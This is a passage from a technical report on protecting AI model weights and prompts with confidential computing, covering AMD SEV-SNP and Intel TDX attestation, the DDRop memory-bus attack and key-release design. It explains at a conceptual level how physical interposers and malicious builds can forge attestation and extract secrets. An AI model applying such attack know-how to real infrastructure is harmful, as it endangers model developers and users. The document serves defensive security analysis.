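| Processor | Fabricked | BreakFAST |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | SNP firmware 29, with mitigation bit 4 | SNP firmware 29, with mitigation bit 4 |
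| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | SNP firmware 28 | Boot loader 12 |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | SNP firmware 5 | TEE component 2 |

A verifier that applied the Zen 5 minimum of 5 to a Zen 4 server would accept firmware 23 versions too old. A verifier that checked only the SNP firmware would miss an outdated boot loader. AMD can revise its bulletins, so the developer has to keep the list of minimums up to date.

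Other fixes appear elsewhere in the attestation report. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives a minimum microcode version, while AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* refers to a separate bit in the platform information. For another flaw, one that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the server maker MiTAC Computing told customers that some platforms needed a firmware update to support attestation as well as the microcode fix. AMD listed SNP firmware 24 as the minimum for the EPYC 7003 series.

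The developer, or someone independent of the provider, has to run the verifier. The verifier must identify the processor model, compare every version component with the minimum for that model, and check any required bits. It must also establish which firmware set up the table. If a provider can install new firmware without repeating the setup, a host could corrupt the table under the old version and then update. The attestation report would then show the new version number even though the table was already corrupted. AMD would have to confirm that a given fix rules this out, or the developer would have to require a restart after the update.

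Even a perfect verifier can require only the fixes that AMD has announced. AMD knew about RMPocalypse for eight months before disclosing it. It sent server makers the main fixes for Fabricked and BreakFAST by mid-December 2025 but did not publish the two bulletins until April and May 2026. Before each disclosure, developers had no public minimum version to enforce, and some providers may still have been running vulnerable firmware.

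After publication, the fix still has to pass from AMD to the server maker and then to the cloud provider. When Mior became public in November 2026, AMD had not yet sent out the platform firmware, which was due in December. A developer that refused every potentially vulnerable machine might have been unable to run its model on AMD hardware.

No patch level protects SEV-SNP against an attacker who tampers with the memory modules. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope and that it plans no fix. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues have since shown in *DDRop* (2026) that a small device on the memory bus can interfere with SEV-SNP virtual machines.

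Checking patch levels is still worthwhile because it blocks attacks whose code is public. But four related attacks in thirteen months make it likely that another remains undiscovered, and leaked model weights can't be revoked like a stolen password. Even if the developer updates every server and changes every key, the thief will still have a working copy of the model.

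## Intel TDX and the DDRop memory attack

Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). AMD manages confidential virtual machines with a separate security processor, while Intel uses a program, the TDX module, which runs on the ordinary cores and has powers over these machines that the hypervisor lacks. This is the commercial design closest to the security monitors in RISC-V research. But the module keeps its page tables and control data in ordinary memory outside the processor. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues showed that DDRop, a device built from $159 of parts, could make that memory keep old contents. They used it to forge the measurement that TDX reports to a remote developer.

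### A signed module above the hypervisor

Intel writes and signs the TDX module. At load time, a small Intel loader verifies the signature and places the module in reserved memory that the hypervisor can't reach. The module then runs in Secure-Arbitration Mode, a processor mode that Intel created for it. Virtual machines in this mode get encrypted memory and register state, integrity protection and remote attestation (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, *Intel TDX Demystified*, 2023).

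KingsGuard's monitor checks a signature on two sections of the developer's program, and the result stays on the provider's machine. In TDX, the signature check covers the monitor itself, and the monitor measures the developer's program. Each attestation report includes the monitor's measurement and version number, so a remote developer can learn which monitor is running and what it loaded.

A valid signature doesn't rule out bugs. Intel rated one flaw in the module, CVE-2026-20885, at 7.0 out of 10 and released firmware updates for it, so a developer needs to require a minimum version, as with AMD. Google's review of TDX 1.5 had to leave out the MCHECK component because its source code wasn't available.

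The module's ownership table has one entry for each physical page, with the page's type and the virtual machine that owns it. It takes up about 1/256 of the memory it covers, the same share as AMD's. Suppose the hypervisor wants to give physical page 1,443 to the virtual machine that holds the model:

1. The hypervisor asks the module to place the page at a particular guest address.
2. The module looks up page 1,443 and refuses if the page already has an owner.
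3. The module fills the page and encrypts the contents with a key that belongs to this virtual machine.
4. It records the new owner and adds the page to the virtual machine's protected page tables.

Only the module can change these page tables, so the host can't swap two pages of weights.

In TDX, the module consults its ownership table before it changes a mapping. The processor then follows the page tables and never reads the ownership table, whereas AMD's hardware compares address translations with its table. If a false entry got into TDX's page tables, the ownership table would not stop the processor from using it.

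Memory encryption provides some protection against that. Intel (2026) defines two modes for it, logical integrity and cryptographic integrity. According to documentation from the vendor enclaive, logical integrity attaches an owner bit to data in memory to mark it as belonging to a confidential virtual machine. One bit can separate confidential virtual machines from the host, but not from each other. Cryptographic integrity adds an authentication code for each 64-byte line, computed with a secret key and the line's physical address, so data that is altered or moved to another address fails the check.

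Neither mode hides which memory a program uses. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google recovered users' prompts from a single record of the memory accesses that a language model's software made while splitting text into tokens. In response, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) states that software inside the enclave can prevent such leaks by following Intel's guidance on side channels. The developer would then have to rewrite the tokeniser so that its memory accesses don't depend on the text.

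### How the measurement reaches the developer

As the module loads a virtual machine's first pages, it extends a hash with their contents and guest addresses. When the hypervisor declares the virtual machine complete, the module fixes the hash, called MRTD. The first pages usually hold only the virtual firmware, so TDX also has four runtime registers (RTMRs) for whatever starts later. Software inside the virtual machine can extend these registers but can't overwrite them, as with a TPM. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, map them as follows:

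| Register | What it covers |
|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR 0 | The firmware's data and configuration |
| RTMR 1 | Operating system kernel, initial file system and start-up parameters |
| RTMR 2 | Applications |
| RTMR 3 | Reserved |

SEV-SNP has an equivalent only for the top row. On TDX, a developer could tie the weights to the attestation report by having the approved software add a hash of the weights to a runtime register before using them.

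The virtual machine adds 64 bytes to the report, usually to include the verifier's random number and identify the key for the encrypted connection. An SGX quoting enclave then signs the report, and Intel's certificates link the signing key to that processor. TDX attestation therefore depends on SGX, and someone who extracts the quoting enclave's key can forge reports for confidential virtual machines that don't exist.

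The runtime registers are only as trustworthy as MRTD, because their values come from software inside the virtual machine. Genuine firmware measures the kernel before starting it, and the kernel can measure what comes next. If an attacker could fake MRTD, a rogue virtual machine could fill in the runtime registers itself.

### Memory without freshness

Freshness is the guarantee that a read returns the latest value written. The memory encryption in TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX doesn't provide it.

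Suppose the developer limits how much text a server may send out each day, to defend against slow theft of the weights, and the inference program keeps the count in memory. The program raises the count from 900,000 words to 901,000, but the write never reaches memory. Once the new value has left the processor's cache, the program will read 900,000 again. The old value decrypts correctly and is in the right page, at the right address and under the right owner, so an ownership check would not detect the dropped write. An attacker who kept dropping these writes could prevent the limit from ever taking effect.

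In simplified form, the processor stores an encrypted value *c* and, in the stricter mode, an authentication code *t*:

c = encrypt(k, a, m)  and  t = MAC(k, a, c)

where k is the key, a the address and m the data. Neither formula contains anything that changes with time, so an old pair stays valid at its address for as long as the key does. To provide freshness, the processor would have to include a version number that rises with every write, and keep that number somewhere the attacker can't reach.

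### What DDRop did

DDRop is a small board that sits between the processor and a memory module. It makes the module reject chosen writes and hides the resulting error from the processor. De Meulemeester and colleagues price the parts at $159 per system for a batch of ten, excluding assembly and research. The board runs at the full speed of DDR5, the memory in current servers. It can be installed in minutes during a single visit, after which someone who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS can run the attack entirely in software. The TDX threat model already includes a malicious host with that control.

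When the hypervisor requests a new page of protected page tables, the TDX module first clears the page by writing empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps entries that the attacker prepared. This worked every time and let the attacker's own confidential virtual machine reach any physical address on the server, because the processor followed the false entries without checking the ownership table.

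How much the attacker gains depends on the integrity mode:

| Result on TDX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt another virtual machine's memory or control data | Yes | No |
| Put another virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory | Yes | No |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

To reach the debug setting, the attacker must overwrite data that the processor encrypted with the victim's key. The overwritten data decrypts to random bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. The host can then copy the victim's memory through the debugging interface and restore the original data, which leaves the victim's attestation status unchanged. An authentication code would detect a write made with the wrong key, but it wouldn't protect the launch measurement in the last row, because the attacker's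 virtual machine has its own key and can overwrite its own control data with valid values.

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), TDX uses logical integrity by default. Cryptographic integrity is the better choice for a developer who can get it, but it would not have prevented the forgery.

On AMD, De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can make an SEV-SNP virtual machine keep running with old memory contents chosen by the attacker. The attack exploits functions that the hypervisor uses to move protected memory, so it needs no bug in the victim's software. They report forged attestation only for TDX, but earlier attacks on SEV-SNP's memory, and the software attacks on its ownership table, had already produced false attestation reports.

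### Why a forged measurement matters more than one leak

Debug mode exposes a virtual machine that is already running on the tampered server. The forgery, like the one in Mior, lets an attacker obtain secrets that the developer hasn't yet sent. The developer's verifier receives a correctly signed report with the approved measurement, so the developer sends the attacker's virtual machine the key to the weights.

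The attacker can repeat this when the developer releases the next model, and can also copy the measurement of any other company's approved program. Changing the keys after a suspected theft doesn't help, because the new keys also go to the attacker.

DDRop worked on an up-to-date TDX system, so the developer has no newer version to require. Checking version numbers therefore doesn't help against DDRop, though it does help against the firmware attacks on AMD.

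For the weights alone, the difference may be smaller than this suggests, since a single leak can give a thief the one copy they need. But the forgery also means the developer can't be sure what is running. A provider could serve users an altered program for months, and every report would identify it as the approved one.

### From misreported memory to dropped writes

Researchers reached this point in under two years. Each earlier attack removed a reason to think physical attacks were too difficult, too expensive or limited to old hardware.

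| Attack | Cost of equipment | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Under $10 | A memory module that misreports its size, so that two addresses lead to the same data |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | A cheap way to read DDR4 traffic and recover SGX's signing key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | Duplicate addresses that appear only after the start-up checks |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | A cheap way to read DDR5 traffic |
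| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Active interference with DDR5 |

Researchers used BadRAM to fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into SEV-SNP virtual machines, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. SGX already had countermeasures, according to Tyson's *BadRAM attack breaches AMD secure VMs using a Raspberry Pi Pico*. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists Zen 3 and Zen 4 server processors as affected. AMD issued firmware updates and recommended memory modules that lock their configuration data.

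Battering RAM got around the new checks with an interposer that behaves normally while the machine starts and creates the duplicate addresses later (Keysight, 2025). The attackers could read and write SGX memory and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, presented the attack as evidence that software fixes had left the underlying hardware exposed.

WireTap and TEE.fail read encrypted memory without changing it. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so an observer can build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to data. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* describes how WireTap recovered the key that SGX's quoting enclave uses to sign reports. An attacker with that key can pose as genuine SGX hardware.

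TEE.fail extended the method to newer servers and extracted keys from TDX, and from SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding turned on (The Hacker News, 2025). Ciphertext hiding restricts only the hypervisor, not a device attached to the memory bus. Unlike DDRop, TEE.fail needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, which made the attack easier to notice.

### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as outside the protection they promise. In its statement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps such attacks out of scope and lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the DDR5 platforms concerned. AMD likewise plans no fix for attacks by someone with access to the motherboard (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*).

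The boundary is less clear than these statements suggest. Intel's white paper on TDX lists limited defences against physical attacks that capture, modify or alias memory contents, but states that TDX "does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks". DDRop is such a replay attack, so Intel did disclose the weakness. TEE.fail is harder to classify because it captures memory traffic, and capture is among the attacks against which the white paper lists limited defences.

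AMD has also released fixes for some attacks that it considers out of scope, including BadRAM. In December 2025 it fixed another that requires physical access, as an additional layer of defence. AMD seems more willing to act when firmware can solve the problem.

Customers often buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the company that holds the machine. The industry's definition encourages this. *Confidential Computing* (Bertani et al.) explains that the Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacking the data economically or logically unviable for attackers including the platform's owner or operator. An attack with a $159 device that a technician can install in minutes is hard to call economically unviable when the data is a valuable model.

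The article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that more than a dozen organisations gave customers confusing, misleading or false assurances. It also notes that chipmakers promote enclaves for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading threat. Moore, a security veteran interviewed for the article, was surprised that the vendors would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

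The vendors can reasonably argue that protection against a malicious hypervisor is valuable on its own. Far more people can attack a server through software than can open its case, and an interposer must be installed in each machine separately. But a cloud provider's technicians can open the case, and De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention supply-chain tampering and access under legal compulsion. A developer who relies on attestation to protect against the provider is assuming a guarantee that neither vendor offers.

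### What a remedy would cost

The thorough solution is an integrity tree. The processor keeps a version number for each line of memory, protects those numbers with further version numbers, and so on up to a single node stored on the chip. An old value fails its check because its version no longer matches.

The tree grows with the memory. If each 64-byte node covers eight lines or nodes below it, a tree over 128 MiB has 7 levels and a tree over 1 TiB has 12. If only the top level were on the chip and none of the other nodes needed were in the cache, each read from the 1 TiB memory would need 11 extra memory reads. The tree would also take up one seventh as much space as the data, or about 146 GiB for 1 TiB.

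Intel used such a tree in the first version of SGX. *SecScale* (2024) reports that the overhead limited enclaves to 128 to 256 MB, and that Intel dropped the tree in the server version, which supports up to 512 GB but allows replay. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the Battering RAM team blamed the same trade-off and called for a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

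A smaller tree that ensures freshness only for the module's page tables and control data might be worthwhile. The TDX forgery depends on stale page tables, so this tree should block it while adding little overhead to ordinary reads. The count of outgoing words in the earlier example would remain exposed.

Until the hardware changes, the remaining defence is to keep attackers away from the machine. An attestation report identifies a genuine processor but not its location, so a dishonest operator could claim to use a well-guarded data centre and run the model in a garage. Several schemes try to close this gap:

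| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware covered | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK signing key | AMD, for registered cloud providers | SEV-SNP | Not available to everyone |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | The owner has to register each machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent | About 5 ms per check |
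| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | TDX in the prototype | About 300 ms for a virtual TPM's statement, 550 ms for a physical one's |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Machines in a shared register | Witnessed visits, tamper-evident tags or similar evidence |

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines Intel's version as a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's scheme works similarly but covers other vendors' chips. The organisation signs the unique number of each processor it manages, and the developer's verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. An attacker who has extracted a signing key from a machine at home fails the comparison, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to a processor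 that the organisation never listed. The organisation can also withdraw a machine without waiting for the chip vendor.

These checks add almost no overhead compared with loading a large model, but they require the developer to trust the provider again. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain from attacking its own hardware. That is plausible for the company as a whole, but reputation does little to restrain a bribed technician, and a court order may leave the provider no choice. A server with a DDRop board installed would still have a valid certificate of ownership. The developer therefore also needs evidence about who can open the servers, how the provider inspects them and where the memory modules came from, none of which appears in an attestation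 report.

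## The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design for confidential inference

TDX and SEV-SNP protect whatever virtual machine a customer loads into them. In a June 2025 white paper (version 1.0), Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, describe what a developer would have to build around such an enclave to serve its own language model. The paper presents a reference design and a list of risks but reports no working system or speed measurements, so it is better evidence of how the parts should fit together than of how well they work.

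### Three parties that don't trust one another

The design has three parties. The model owner, usually the developer that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and the architecture (the layout of the model's calculations) from the other two. The data owner sends the prompts and wants to keep them and the answers private. The service provider supplies the machines and wants to be able to show that it can't read any of this.

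A system can protect the weights, the users' data or both. If it protects only the weights, the provider may decrypt prompts when they arrive and pass them to the enclave, so the provider can read every conversation but can't copy the model. To protect the prompts as well, the user's software has to verify the enclave's attestation and encrypt each prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

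NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists seven parties instead of three, including an authority that releases keys and a supplier of the software that starts the enclave. The longer list makes it easier to see who could break the arrangement. For instance, NVIDIA warns that confidential computing does not protect against a compromised administrator of the key release.

How much the developer controls depends on which kind of cloud service it uses. If it rents infrastructure (virtual machines, GPUs and storage), it builds its own serving stack, chooses the enclave's image and decides when to update. If a provider instead sells the model's answers through its own inference service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, the provider runs more of the software and receives the users' requests. The developer's only remaining controls may then be its review of the enclave program and its hold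 on the key.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) look for misuse across a customer's conversations. When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock or a Google-managed deployment, responsibility for operating these safeguards moves to the cloud provider, and the data stays in the provider's environment, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

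### From encrypted file to running model

The design depends on a key service, which stores keys and decides who may use them. The weights travel like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random data key. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays in the key service, and uploads both results to the provider's storage.
2. The provider's software on the host starts the enclave from an image that contains no secrets.
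3. The host copies the encrypted weights into the enclave through a single predefined channel, the enclave's only link to the outside.
4. The enclave generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It obtains an attestation report that contains its measurement and the public key.
5. Through the host, the enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the report and the encrypted data key.
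6. The key service verifies the report and compares the measurement with its list of approved programs. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads the model.
8. Prompts arrive, and the enclave returns answers.

In symbols, let W be the weights, D the data key, M the master key and P the enclave's public key. The provider stores

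enc(D, W) and enc(M, D)

and the key service returns

enc(P, D)

The host handles all three values and can read none of them.

The public key has to be inside the signed report. Otherwise, the host could replace it with its own in transit and receive a data key it could decrypt. The new key pair also makes replaying an old report nearly useless, because the key service would encrypt its reply for an enclave whose private key the host never had.

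With two layers of keys, the key service processes only 32 bytes, however large the model is. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can safely encrypt at most about 64 GiB in one message, so 140 GB of weights must be split into at least three messages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a developer could exceed a cipher's limits by using one key for too many models or by repeatedly encrypting the same weights.

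Anthropic and Pattern Labs also advise against treating the encrypted file as harmless. A thief can keep a copy for years and wait for someone to steal the key or find a weakness in the encryption.

The enclave's image contains no secrets because anyone who obtains it can reverse-engineer it. It is a general-purpose program that can load many models, and the details of each model arrive in encrypted form. The developer can therefore release a new model without changing the image, which leaves reviewers fewer versions to examine. But the measurement is the same whichever model is loaded, so the attestation report doesn't reveal which one the enclave is running.

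### Where to keep the master key

Whoever can use the master key outside an enclave can decrypt the weights without attacking any hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep it:

| Place | What an attacker with the developer's cloud account could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Change the access policy and decrypt the weights | The provider could bypass the policy too |
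| The developer's own machine, perhaps with another provider | Copy the encrypted weights and stop the enclaves | The developer has to build a secure key service and verify attestation correctly |
| Inside the enclave | Copy the encrypted weights and stop the enclave, possibly destroying the key | Enclaves often have no private storage that survives a restart |

The provider's key service is the most convenient option because it may already support rules such as "decrypt only for this measurement". But those rules are software settings. In the white paper's example, an attacker takes over the administrator account of a developer that uses Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, then edits the policy to gain access, all without involving the enclave or its ownership table.

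Keeping the key on the developer's own machine prevents that policy edit, unless the stolen account also gives access to that machine. The attacker could still start the approved enclave, which would receive the key, but it wouldn't release the weights.

An old image with a known flaw, like release 12 in the SGX example, might pass them on if its measurement were still on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call an attack that uses such an image "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

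When the key service runs inside the enclave, the master key never leaves protected memory, so no outside administrator can release it. But if the enclave has nowhere safe to store the key, the developer has to keep the enclave running permanently, and a power cut could make the encrypted weights unreadable. The developer also has to get the weights into the enclave before they can be encrypted with the master key, which exists only there.

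None of the three places protects against the kind of forged attestation that Mior and DDRop made possible. Even if the key service ran inside an enclave, the developer would have to rely on an attestation report to decide where to upload the next model.

For most developers, a separate machine seems the best compromise. It removes the provider's direct access to the master key, and an attack that reads one enclave's memory exposes one data key instead of the key that protects every model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging each decryption and, for especially risky models, disconnecting the key service except when an enclave needs to load weights. An unexpected request in the log might be the only sign of a theft, though logging wouldn't prevent one.

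### A measurement is only as good as the build

Someone has to decide which measurements the key service should approve, and that decision depends on how each image was made.

Suppose the provider builds the enclave image. The developer has reviewed the source code, which decrypts the weights, loads the model and answers prompts. Before building the image, the provider adds a few lines that send the data key to the host. It then publishes the hash of the altered image as the measurement of the new release, and the developer adds that hash to the list of approved measurements. When the enclave starts, the hardware measures the image correctly, the measurement matches the one on the list, and the key service releases the key. Every attestation check has passed, but the provider can now decrypt the weights.

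The developer could do the same to its users by building an image that records their prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore conclude that no party should have sole control of the build, and that each party with something to lose must be able to examine the source. The developer and the provider can share the code privately, but if users want to check what happens to their prompts, the code has to be open to them too.

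Source review doesn't help if the finished program differs from the source. The white paper offers three ways to connect them:

- In a reproducible build, several parties build the image separately and compare the results. In the example, the developer's own build would have a different hash from the provider's, and the developer would refuse to approve it.
- In a binary comparison, analysts use tools such as BinDiff to check the finished program against the source.
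- The parties can use a finished image from an outside group that publishes its own evidence.

Reproducible builds give the clearest answer, but two untampered builds can differ because of a timestamp, the order of files or a newer version of a library. The developer has to remove such differences when compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the enclave image. Binary comparison avoids this work, but an analyst has to judge whether each difference is harmless and could miss a small backdoor. Relying on an outside group's image helps only if somebody has verified the group's evidence.

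Even a perfect match proves only that the image came from the source. If everyone downloads the same compromised library, their images will match but all be compromised. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that the tools for building some enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have altered them. They recommend starting from an empty container and adding only what the program needs. An inference program can't be very small, though, since it needs an operating system kernel, GPU drivers and large mathematical libraries.

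Recent incidents show how much this outside code matters. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at NEAR AI, a company that serves models from enclaves. In November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside the company's protected machines, even though the enclave hardware worked as designed. The attacker used two flaws, one in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and one in NEAR AI's own software. The company had also never set a password for a sensitive administrative function.

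Outside reviewers nearly prevented the breach. The company teemoon had published a review of every NEAR AI image since July and had reported the missing password in August, but it missed the flaws that made the attack possible. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying the services of NEAR AI and its competitor Phala. Open source code allows outsiders to review it, but they may not have enough time or skill to find the flaws.

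NVIDIA's design requires less openness. The parties can agree on signed files, approved measurements and logging rules without reading each other's private source code, although NVIDIA suggests source review or reproducible builds for more demanding cases. A developer with trade secrets is more likely to accept this arrangement, but the data owner has to trust whoever supplied the image. NVIDIA lists a malicious image from the model provider as a threat its design doesn't cover.

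Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, identifies the same conflict between auditing a developer's software and protecting its techniques. The white paper proposes publishing a general-purpose loading program and keeping everything valuable in the encrypted model files. This works well if those files contain only numbers and a description of the model's layers, but developers also write specialised GPU code to make their models faster. If the loading program accepts such code as part of an encrypted model, reviewers can examine the whole image without seeing some of the most important software that runs in the enclave.

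### Inputs that arrive after launch

A running language model depends on several things besides the image that the hardware measures at launch. Most of the remedies below go beyond the white paper, which concentrates on the image and the encrypted weights:

| Input | When it usually arrives | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and inference program | At launch | Include them in the measurement |
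| Weights and architecture | After key release | Check a signature and an expected hash before loading them |
| Configuration | At launch or restart | Put it in the image, or include its hash in the attestation report |
| Adapters | While the service is running | Require the developer's signature and a current version number, and record the hash |
| Compiled accelerator code | At start-up or first use | Compile it during the build, or compile it in the enclave and authenticate any saved copy |

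Encryption methods such as AES-GCM detect changes to the encrypted weights file, so a host without the data key can't alter individual weights. But the host may still be able to choose which model is loaded. The enclave sends the encrypted data key to the key service, so a dishonest host could supply last year's weights together with last year's encrypted key. The measurement would be the same, and a key service that checked only the measurement would release the old key.

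The developer can prevent this by having the key service approve particular combinations of image and model. On TDX, a hash of the weights stored in a runtime register would also show which model the enclave had loaded. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, which draws on the white paper, has the developer sign the weights as well as encrypt them. Someone who stole the data key could then encrypt altered weights but couldn't sign them.

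Unsafe configuration settings can defeat the system's other protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give debug mode and an overly broad list of permitted network connections as examples. In the Phala breach, according to Miller, the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed its protection. An attestation policy that rejects every unapproved setting would be safer than one that looks for a few known bad ones. TDX and SEV-SNP reports both have a field for a hash of configuration data supplied at launch, which the verifier can compare with an approved value.

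Cohere deals with this by treating the container policy and the virtual machine's launch settings as part of the trusted software. Both can be inspected, and the system enforces them while it runs. The containers inside the virtual machine are also checked, so a host can't start the approved machine and then load a different inference server into it.

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour for a customer or a task. A server may load and remove them many times a day, so restarting the enclave for each one is impractical. A signature check suits them better, and a load-time check like KingsGuard's could be useful here if the signature covered the adapter's contents. The check also needs a version number or a list of current adapters to keep out withdrawn ones. The enclave would also have to report the adapter's hash for users to know which adapter was used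 to answer them.

Compiled accelerator code is easy to overlook. Many inference programs compile part of their GPU code at start-up to suit a particular model and chip, then save the result for reuse. If they save it on the host's disk without authentication, the host can replace it before the next start. The white paper lists extra programs on the accelerator as a risk because they could read protected memory from within. How far the hardware can verify such programs depends on the GPU's confidential mode.

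As Gloria Z points out, frontier models don't fit in a single enclave, so the developer has to verify every machine that holds part of the model, check that all of them loaded matching parts, and protect the connections between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of scope, so their design covers a single machine more fully than the clusters that serve the largest models.

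### RAND's conditions for protecting weights

The white paper takes its strictest requirements from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. That report defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, and they aim to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels when it is available, on three conditions:

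- The enclave includes protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside the enclave.
- Someone has specified, audited and signed the code in advance, and the audit confirms that it doesn't leak the weights.

DDRop showed that the condition on physical attacks is very hard to meet with current processors. Guards, cameras and locked server cages reduce the risk, but they are separate from the enclave. A developer that uses TDX or SEV-SNP on a provider's premises can't cite the chip as evidence that it meets this part of SL4.

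The condition on keys effectively requires a key service inside the enclave, which rules out the more practical option of running it on a separate machine. RAND's choice makes sense against a state that could bribe or threaten the developer's administrators, but it offers less protection against one that can tamper with memory modules.

For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who look for undiscovered flaws in every component that protects the weights. Such a team would probably find some, given the attacks on AMD's ownership table.

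RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes memory encryption as ensuring the integrity of data and code even if an attacker controls the operating system. That description is too strong, because the memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee freshness.

Protecting weights during inference also achieves little if an unencrypted copy remains in the developer's storage. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training inside enclaves, or destroying the unencrypted weights once the developer has prepared the encrypted version. Either would prevent even most of the developer's staff from accessing the model. Both are much harder than confidential inference, because researchers normally need access to a model to study and improve it.

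### What developers have announced since

Since the white paper appeared, AI developers have publicly emphasized protecting customers' data more than protecting their own weights. Demand for data protection comes from companies that want to use frontier models without letting the developer see their documents.

OpenAI is testing a service called Private Inference, which a small group of business customers began using in November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The service processes prompts in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", so that the company can't read them. This is close to the data-protection half of the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design. Apple and WhatsApp had already built consumer services on similar principles.

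A provider that can't read prompts has trouble detecting misuse, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced systems for this. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated tools to look for dangerous patterns across many conversations. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI staff receive only a short signal about the type of activity, while the customer keeps the content or the keys to it.

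Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after working on it with more than 100 customers and three cloud providers. A public beta followed in November. EFS stores conversations in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. According to Pogorelec, its privacy depends on where the data is stored, who holds the keys and which automated systems may read the data. Customers can keep an audit log, which shows that a system read some data but doesn't identify the system's code the way attestation does. EFS and Private Inference therefore offer different kinds of assurance.

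Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted is closer to the full design. It runs in a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine with a protected NVIDIA GPU, and Cohere builds the virtual machine's image reproducibly. Intel Trust Authority, which is independent of both Cohere and the cloud provider, verifies the attestation. On TDX machines, Intel therefore both makes the protected processor and verifies its reports. Cohere acknowledges that outsiders cannot inspect some of the firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform. Kerner (2026) reported in September, in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, that the company also planned to publish its full serving stack for auditors. Cohere's stated goal is to hide prompts and answers, and it makes no comparable promise to release weights only to attested machines.

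Cloud and chip companies now sell many of the parts needed for confidential inference. Google Cloud offers software that lets a customer's program verify an inference server and send it encrypted prompts. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a design for company data centres that supports frontier models and includes attestation and key management. A developer still has to decide what to approve and who controls the keys.

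*Private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. The essay argues that such systems would protect weights as well as prompts, because a thief would have to break the same defences to reach either. That is a good reason to expect commercial demand for privacy to help with weight security, provided the developer encrypts the weights and ties their release to attestation. An enclave that protects prompts does not protect weights that are also stored unencrypted on the host's disk.

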